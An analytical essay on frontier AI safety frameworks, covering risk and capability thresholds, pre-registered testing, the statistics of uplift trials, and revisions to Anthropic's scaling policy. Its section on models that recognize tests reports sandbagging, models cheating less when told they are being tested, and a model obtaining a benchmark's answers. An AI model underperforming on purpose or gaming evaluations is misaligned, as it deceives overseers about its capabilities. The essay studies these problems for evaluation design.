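Suppose a developer sets its risk threshold for a release at $100 million a year of added expected harm from break-ins at mid-sized companies. In its threat model, criminal groups make 200 attempts a year, 4% succeed without the AI model's help, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Each extra percentage point of success adds $10 million a year, so the risk threshold allows ten extra points. The capability threshold is therefore a 14% success rate with the AI model's help, which evaluators can test in a trial.

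The developer needs the risk threshold to explain why the limit is 14% and not 30%. A critic who thinks there are 400 attempts a year can then use the threshold to show that the limit should be 9%. The developer can also use the same unit of harm for different threats, so that it doesn't unknowingly accept far more danger from one than from another. The threshold also separates the question of how much harm is acceptable from the factual question of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to answer the first question.

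Regulators in other industries already set risk thresholds in advance. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

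A fixed risk threshold stops a developer from deciding after a bad result that more harm is acceptable. But it also gives the developer a reason to underestimate the harm, for example by assuming 100 attempts instead of 200. The developer could also split the threat into parts and set a separate limit for each. If it allowed $100 million of harm from each of ten kinds of attack, it would be accepting $1 billion in total. American rocket launch regulators avoided this problem when they replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit for all three. Still, Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to inform a capability threshold, not to determine it.

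### What to fix in advance

Even a well-chosen threshold has little force if the developer can choose the test afterwards. Before testing begins, it should write down the following:

| What to fix | What the developer could do if it were left open |
|---|---|
| Test version, including the software around the model and the grounds for discarding a run | Blame a bad result on a fault in the test |
| Number of trials | Stop while the results look good, or repeat the test until they do |
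| Compute budget | Give the model too little to succeed |
| Elicitation effort | Skip techniques that attackers would use |
| Decision rule | Decide afterwards how many successes are too many |
| Response | Admit that the model crossed the threshold and release it anyway |
| Who may change any of these | Let the people who want the release rewrite the rest |

The number of trials can greatly affect a model's chance of passing. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of attempts, and the developer will clear it if ten attempts in a row fail. The model has a 35% chance of passing. If the developer can find a reason to discard any batch that includes a break-in and run another, up to three batches in all, the chance rises to 72%.

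The result can also depend on the compute budget. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated company network in which models improved by up to 59% when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so a claim that it is below the threshold means little unless the developer states the budget.

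When a developer fixes these details, others can see where it falls short. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a review of the policy's first year. In that review, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Whether or not that was right, it could identify the late tests and the failure to establish the margin only because it had already committed to a deadline and a margin.

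Anthropic nevertheless stopped specifying its tests in advance when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons not to specify a test years ahead, but a developer can still specify one a week before using it on a particular model. The developer can also add a better test later, as long as a good result on the new test cannot override a bad result on the old one.

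In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the 2024 rewrite gave the decision to a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models. Another participant replied that the old policy hadn't specified any test in full detail either, and that the chief executive's role was to approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. The reply is fair about the old policy, but the chief executive still has an incentive to release models.

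### A trigger that fires after one success

Anterola and colleagues propose a cybersecurity trigger that sets much of this in advance. Testers register the number of attempts beforehand, then run the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens per attempt and fixed software around the model. The developer must strengthen its safeguards if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the model's rate of full completions exceeds zero.

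A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower end is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed. For two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

Anterola and colleagues used the lower bound so that the decision would not depend on "a single noisy draw". But the bound exceeds zero after any success, however many attempts fail, because a model whose true success rate was zero would never succeed. The bound is about 0.25% with one success in ten attempts and about 0.0025% with one in 1,000. The rule therefore requires a response after any success, and calculating the bound doesn't change the decision.

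| True success rate | Chance that the trigger fires in 10 attempts | Chance that it fires in 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Responding after one success may still be sensible. A model that gets through all 32 steps once in ten attempts can do so, even if only by luck, and an attacker with money for 100 attempts could get lucky too. The bigger worry is a false success caused by a badly configured network or a scoring mistake. Confidence intervals don't account for such errors because they are calculated as if every recorded success were real. Testers should decide beforehand how they will check the record of a successful attempt, and perhaps repeat the test on a freshly built network.

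A developer that wants to ignore very rare successes has to choose a rate above zero. If it required the lower bound on the success rate to exceed 5%, the trigger would be at least three successes in ten attempts, but a model with a true rate of 20% would fall short of that about two-thirds of the time. Anterola and colleagues avoided choosing a rate because people could dispute any particular number, whereas the change from no completions to some is easy to see. But they already knew that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack twice in ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview six times, so their rule can be a pre-commitment only for later models.

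### What ten failures can rule out

Anterola and colleagues list three earlier models as having success rates below 5% because two failed all ten attempts and the other failed all 15, but these are too few attempts to support that figure. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so ten failures rule out only rates of 26% or more at 95% confidence. Fifteen failures rule out only rates above about 18%.

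To rule out a success rate *p* at this level of confidence, testers need *n* failures in a row, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

For low success rates, the number of attempts needed is roughly three divided by the rate. A success rate of 0.5% was enough to give the criminal group described earlier a better than even chance of breaking in. Ruling out that rate would take about 600 attempts, which would cost about $150,000 at $250 each.

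The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if one of the 59 attempts succeeds. It could plan 93 attempts from the start, which can rule out a 5% rate even with one success. But it can't plan 59 and add 34 more only after seeing a success. That gives the model a second chance to pass, and raises the probability of wrongly clearing a model with a 5% rate from just under 5% to 7.5%.

After ten failed attempts, the testers' true success rate could still be zero or 20%. A developer that responds only when testers demonstrate the danger would do nothing, while one that responds unless they rule it out would add safeguards. Both could say they followed the evidence, so the decision rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. When the potential harm is large and safeguards are cheap, the developer should usually bear it.

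### Safety margins and early warnings

A threshold should sit below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, because a test may underestimate the model's capabilities and people may improve the model afterward. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to allow for the possibility that someone would steal the model or fine-tune it in the following months. The original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

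An *early-warning threshold* is a level of ability below the capability threshold at which the developer starts to prepare. Suppose the capability threshold is a 20% success rate, the rate could double every three months, and the safeguards take six months to build. The developer needs to start work when the rate reaches 5%. If it tests only every three months, a model could be just below 5% at one test and almost 10% at the next, so the warning level has to be 2.5%.

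Ruling out a rate of 2.5% would take 119 failures in a row. It often takes less testing to base the warning on an easier task that a model would master first. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this for the automation of AI research. Anthropic tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If it couldn't, Anthropic considered the higher thresholds ruled out. If it could, Anthropic would begin testing for those thresholds, publish an update, and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place.

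A wide margin will sometimes lead the developer to prepare for a danger that is still far away. An early-warning threshold also stops being informative once every new model crosses it. The developer then has to test for the dangerous ability itself, which is usually slower and more expensive.

### How outside reviewers scored the thresholds

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the low scores were for practices that at least one developer had already adopted.

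Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None specified both a severity and a probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say how likely such harm would have to be to be unacceptable. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

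OpenAI was a partial exception on capability thresholds. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the threshold is at least measurable.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company could score well with a precise but badly chosen threshold. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third. Still, the findings about missing probabilities and numbers are easy to check against the published frameworks.

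The researchers also found that some commitments had become vaguer. Google DeepMind had once said, as an example, that doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research would cross its threshold. In September 2025 it replaced this with substantial acceleration "from historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. Neither company gave a clear justification, so an outsider could not tell whether it had learned something or wanted more freedom.

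### Anthropic's old promise and its replacement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, it would use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

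Anthropic had set the thresholds and the responses, but not the tests. It also had not yet worked out the safeguards for the highest thresholds. It expected these to need a stricter standard, which it planned to describe later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of this in February with the split described earlier between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments. The recommendations call for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than lists of required safeguards for future models.

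Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, test results had often fallen in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. It had added safeguards in such cases, but the ambiguous results had not helped it persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the highest thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for instance, considers it currently impossible to secure model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

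On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about these constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The SaferAI researchers noted that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause unilaterally but had explained its reasons at length, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI.

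The honesty argument is strong if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. But the old promise let staff and outsiders predict what would follow a bad result, and gave them a clear breach to point to if Anthropic ignored one. The new policy does both less well. Ambiguous results were no reason to abandon the promise, since Anthropic had written the rule about unproven safety for that situation. The better reason to abandon it is that a pause by one company might do little good, depending on what its competitors would do.

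One of the new public goals shows how much pre-commitment remains. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws, and gave itself until 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal in October. Because Anthropic had fixed a deadline and a comparison, it could have failed visibly. But it judged the result itself, and the goal did not make any release conditional on success.

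### Later changes to the thresholds

Anthropic has revised two of its thresholds since then. One concerns AI that automates AI research:

| Version | When a model or the company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic; a higher threshold requires a dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
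| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but Anthropic makes clear that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. Under the old rule, Anthropic would soon have had to treat a model as having crossed it.

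However, Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding that. The threshold required a level of security that Anthropic had already introduced for some models in May 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 covers that risk separately.

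In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold by specifying that it would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But an outsider could not have learned from testing any released model that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

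The other revision concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, read literally, this described Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about. It said it would probably change the wording.

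A revision in May raised the ability required to meet the threshold but lowered the required harm. A model now has to be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, and the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

### When a revision is learning

A developer that never revised its thresholds would ignore what it learned about models and attackers. Popper faced a similar problem with scientists who saved a theory by adding assumptions. He accepted such assumptions only if they made the theory easier to refute.

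By that standard, the new threshold for novel weapons is an improvement. It specifies the team, the help the team would otherwise need and a comparison with the AI models of 2023. Experts can at least debate whether a model meets it, which was much harder with the earlier wording, "significantly help". The July change to the research threshold does worse, because it depends on what Anthropic expects and what Anthropic considers a plausible cause.

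A developer that changes a threshold should still apply the old rule to any model it has already tested, and use the new rule from the next model on. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic instead interpreted the threshold according to its purpose, cleared the model, and changed the text a month later. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic set aside an unwelcome result before it had a better rule. It could have declared the threshold crossed and extended its existing protections to more uses, as planned in version 3.0 for that case. It could then have revised the wording.

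The case also shows why it matters who may interpret a policy. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can propose amendments, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer alone can make "judgment calls on policy interpretation". A developer could therefore avoid the safeguards on amendments by reinterpreting a threshold instead of changing it. A policy would prevent this if it required the same approval for any interpretation that clears a model the literal wording would block.

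It also matters whether the developer would have made the same change after a result it liked. Nobody can observe that directly, but an outsider can check whether the revisions all loosen the policy. Anthropic removed the safety buffer, the fixed tests and the promise to pause, but it also tightened the policy by adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and, in April 2026, by giving the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

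A looser policy doesn't always lead to looser behaviour. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom lets it respond to dangers that no threshold anticipated, but outsiders can't tell from the policy which finding would lead to the next pause or which would end this one.

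Sometimes a developer discovers that a threshold is plainly wrong just when a model crosses it. It can then make an open exception by recording that the model crossed the threshold, explaining why it will not respond as promised, and saying what evidence would show that the exception was a mistake. This still breaks the commitment, but it leaves the bad result on record. If the developer makes exceptions for three models in a row, others can see that the threshold no longer restrains it.

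## Choosing tests and reading a negative result

A developer might set a threshold of a 14% success rate for attackers using its model, but it can rarely measure that rate directly. Most tests measure something easier, such as whether the model can answer questions about one part of the attack. More realistic tests cost more, so the developer can run fewer of them.

Developers mainly use automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials, according to Zhang. Benchmarks are the cheapest because they need no participants, and a developer can run one on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on such questions in their own specialties. That score is strong evidence that o3 had expert knowledge of these problems, but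 it does not show that novices could use that knowledge.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A single success can refute a claim that nobody could get such help. But the outcome depends on which specialists the developer hires and what resources it gives them. Without a comparison group, the developer also cannot measure uplift.

Only an uplift trial measures both success rates in a claim such as "the model raises novices' success from 5% to 20%". In such a trial, researchers give the model to some participants and compare them with others who don't have it.

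| Test | Cost | Realism | A claim it can contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Low | Low: the model answers set questions on its own | "The model lacks the knowledge for this step" |
| Expert red-teaming | Moderate: specialists' time | Medium: skilled people question the model freely but usually don't carry out the plan | "Nobody can get this help from the model" |
| Uplift trial | High: many participants, sometimes for months | High: people with the attacker's skills do the task or a harmless version of it | "The model raises novices' success rate by 15 points" |

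Even a trial can overstate what attackers would achieve. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* points out that researchers remove some of an attacker's obstacles when they provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal.

The Forum describes a sequence that leaves the expensive tests for last. A developer first compares the new model on benchmarks with an older one already judged safe, and can stop there if the new model is clearly weaker. Otherwise, the developer checks whether the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. If the developer finds no missing skill, it simulates a large part of the attack, for example in an uplift trial. Since such trials cost too much to repeat for every model, the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to models of similar ability.

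### Bottleneck tests

A *bottleneck test* checks whether the model can get an attacker past a required step that usually stops people. If the attacker still can't complete that step, the attack pathway fails, however much the model helps with the other steps.

Suppose a threat model includes the claim that novices with the AI model's help could complete an attack in at least 20% of attempts. They would then have to complete every required step at least 20% of the time. If 60 novices try the hardest step with the AI model's help and all fail, the result rules out a success rate of 5% or more on that step at 95% confidence, and therefore also rules out the claimed 20% for the whole attack.

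This test doesn't need a control group. If people with the model succeed less than 5% of the time, the model's uplift must be less than five percentage points, whatever people without it can do. The developer can therefore run the test with half as many people and doesn't have to simulate the other steps.

However, the argument works only if attackers cannot get around the step. An attacker might hire someone to do it or buy the result. The Forum notes that a model that fails to think up new biological threats could still help in untested ways. It also notes that an attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Better software tools might also let the same model pass the test a year later.

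### Two trials with different answers

Two trials published in 2026 tested whether language models help novices with biology. One found no significant difference in the laboratory, and the other found a large improvement on written and computer-based tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial similar to the one that Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, proposed in 2024. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

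Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

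On easier measures, the models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step except one. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

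The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. The researchers could not conclude that any participant could have carried out a whole project alone.

The other trial, led by a different Zhang, took place on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet, with AI answers in search results switched off. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants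 had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The researchers also report an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), which they incorrectly describe as how many times as accurate the novices with models were. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts without models scored 22%, although they had at most 30 minutes for each question.

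These results come from few people, especially for the written questions. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary novices. A few found some of the questions online. In one long virology task, people with models did no better than the others (53% and 58%), perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the most useful scientific paper.

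#### How both results can be true

A novice can write down a correct answer without being able to carry it out. For example, someone who knows how to keep cells alive may still contaminate them. Zhang and colleagues measured the answers, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could produce the physical result.

Lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation, though. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so by that count lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

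But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and been equally good at the laboratory work, there would have been about 25 successes. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

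This matters for a threat model that relies on practical skill as a permanent barrier. A developer might have claimed that novices would fail in the laboratory however good the model's advice was. The transcripts show that the advice in the laboratory trial was often wrong, so the trial hardly tested that claim, even though its main result seems to support it.

The trials bear on different claims:

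| Claim in a threat model | Evidence from the trials |
|---|---|
| Novices cannot get expert-level written answers from a model | The written trial contradicts it for several kinds of question |
| With a mid-2025 model, at least 20% of novices can complete the core laboratory tasks | The laboratory trial contradicts it |
| A mid-2025 model doubles novices' success in the laboratory | The laboratory trial was too small to tell |
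| A late-2026 model gives novices little help in the laboratory | Neither trial tested it |

If the true success rate with models had been 20%, four or fewer of the 77 people would have succeeded in only about one trial in 4,400. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a rate that high, even though it is weak evidence about the difference between the groups. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, similarly concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

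The result also surprised forecasters. In a survey, specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This forecast gives a developer a reason to repeat the trial, since a positive result would change its estimate of the harm.

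### How many people a trial needs

The *power* of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison between two success rates, *p*₁ without the model and *p*₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or about 137 people in each group. A slightly more exact version gives about 140, or 280 in total.

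| True success rates | People needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 75 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

With 75 people in each group, the trial would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, so a developer could not reasonably treat a negative result as proof of safety.

Hong and colleagues had this problem. They planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 75 people in each group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Success was much rarer than they had assumed. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A larger trial would have needed even more laboratory time than the 22,000-plus hours that participants spent in this one.

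At the usual 80% power, a trial misses a real effect one time in five. That may be acceptable in an exploratory study, but a developer that wants to rely on a negative result needs a lower chance of a miss. With 95% power, the trial to detect a rise from 5% to 15% would need about 230 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter limit on false alarms, a 0.5% chance, for new causal claims. Meeting that limit with 80% power would take about 240 people in each group. The stricter limit makes a claim of danger more reliable, but without a larger trial it would also make a real danger easier to miss.

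A trial also loses power if people in the control group use AI anyway. McCaslin and colleagues warn that they may use it after hours or come across it in search results, and that participants who know each other may share answers. Suppose one in five people in the control group secretly used the model and got its full benefit. The group's success rate would rise from 5% to 7%, and the researchers would need about 240 people in each group instead of 140. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

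Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. After a pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommended describing in detail how an AI system changes the way people work, and argued that these studies do not currently feed into yes-or-no decisions. Release decisions often are yes-or-no, and a description alone cannot show that a success rate is below a threshold. But a description can help explain a result, which adding participants would not do. In the laboratory trial, the transcripts showed that the models had given bad advice, which could not be seen from the success rates.

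### Other ways a negative result can mislead

A large trial can still miss a danger if the participants don't use the model's full abilities. In the written trial, the best models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to the model.

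Whether this makes a trial misleading depends on the attacker. If real novices would use the model just as badly, their poor results are realistic. But people learn, and someone could write software that asks the right questions for them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, with confidence intervals. If the model does much better alone than with a novice, better instructions or software could increase its uplift. The score of the model alone isn't an upper limit, because novices with models beat the best model on one broad set of difficult questions.

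Tests of a model alone can also have elicitation gaps. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratory projects and asked what the researchers should do next. The best two met only about 41% of the scoring criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not used. Whether evaluators should provide such hints depends on what the assumed attacker knows.

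Refusals can hide a model's ability too, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also recommends distinguishing the model's real limits from failures that an attacker could easily fix, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool.

Short time limits have a similar effect. People with models got further in the laboratory tasks, and some might have finished with another month. In the written trial, novices with models improved over time on most benchmarks, while those without models hardly improved. If the researchers had stopped the trial early, they would have found a smaller difference.

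By the time researchers publish a trial, the models in it may be out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to make a computer program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. The task didn't involve biology, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. But a developer should put an expiry date on any negative result, and when it has a new model, it should retest at least the steps where the old model gave bad advice.

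A benchmark can become too easy to detect an improvement. If an older model answered 96% of the questions correctly and a new one answers 97%, the new model could still be much more capable, because the older model left only 4% of the questions to improve on, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. A *saturated* benchmark like this can't support the claim that a new model adds little risk. The developer needs harder questions, or a test of the next obstacle.

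### Models that recognize tests

A test may also give the wrong answer because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Evaluators call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately does worse than it could. A developer might then rule out an ability that the model would use after release.

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that AI models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

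A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

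*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tested Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence explaining that it was a test of their behavior. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and the author calls the result very tentative.

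*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true.

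Test awareness can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web research test and obtained the answers to it.

These findings show that test results can be wrong in either direction. The findings mostly concern how models behave when they face a rule or a temptation, so they are only indirect evidence that a model would hide an ability in biology or hacking. Developers can check for hidden ability by training the model a little on the task. If its score jumps, it probably had much of the ability already. Developers can also compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did. An uplift trial may be harder for a model to recognize as a test than a benchmark is, because the model receives ordinary questions from people trying to do the task.

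The possibility of sandbagging can also make a claim of danger impossible to refute. Someone who believes a model is dangerous can explain away every failure by suggesting the model held back or that a better prompt would have worked. Evaluators should therefore agree before the test on how much elicitation is enough and which checks would count as evidence against sandbagging. If the model then fails the test and the checks find no sign of sandbagging, anyone who still claims it is hiding the ability should have to offer new evidence.

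### When a negative result can support a rule-out

All these problems make it easier to show danger than safety. As Zhang notes in the study of attacker profiles, Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods to clearly rule out that a model has reached its next threshold for weapons of mass destruction.

Even if Krueger is right that no test can show a model to be safe in general, a release decision usually depends on narrower claims. A large enough test of a necessary step can support the claim that a particular kind of attacker, using a particular model and set of tools, would succeed less often than the threshold allows. Testers don't have to try every possible attack, because every version of the pathway includes that step.

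For this to work, the step has to be as necessary and as difficult as the threat model assumes. Experts can misjudge that. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because people traditionally learn the technique from a mentor, but more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. A threat model that treated this step as the main barrier would have been wrong even for novices without AI.

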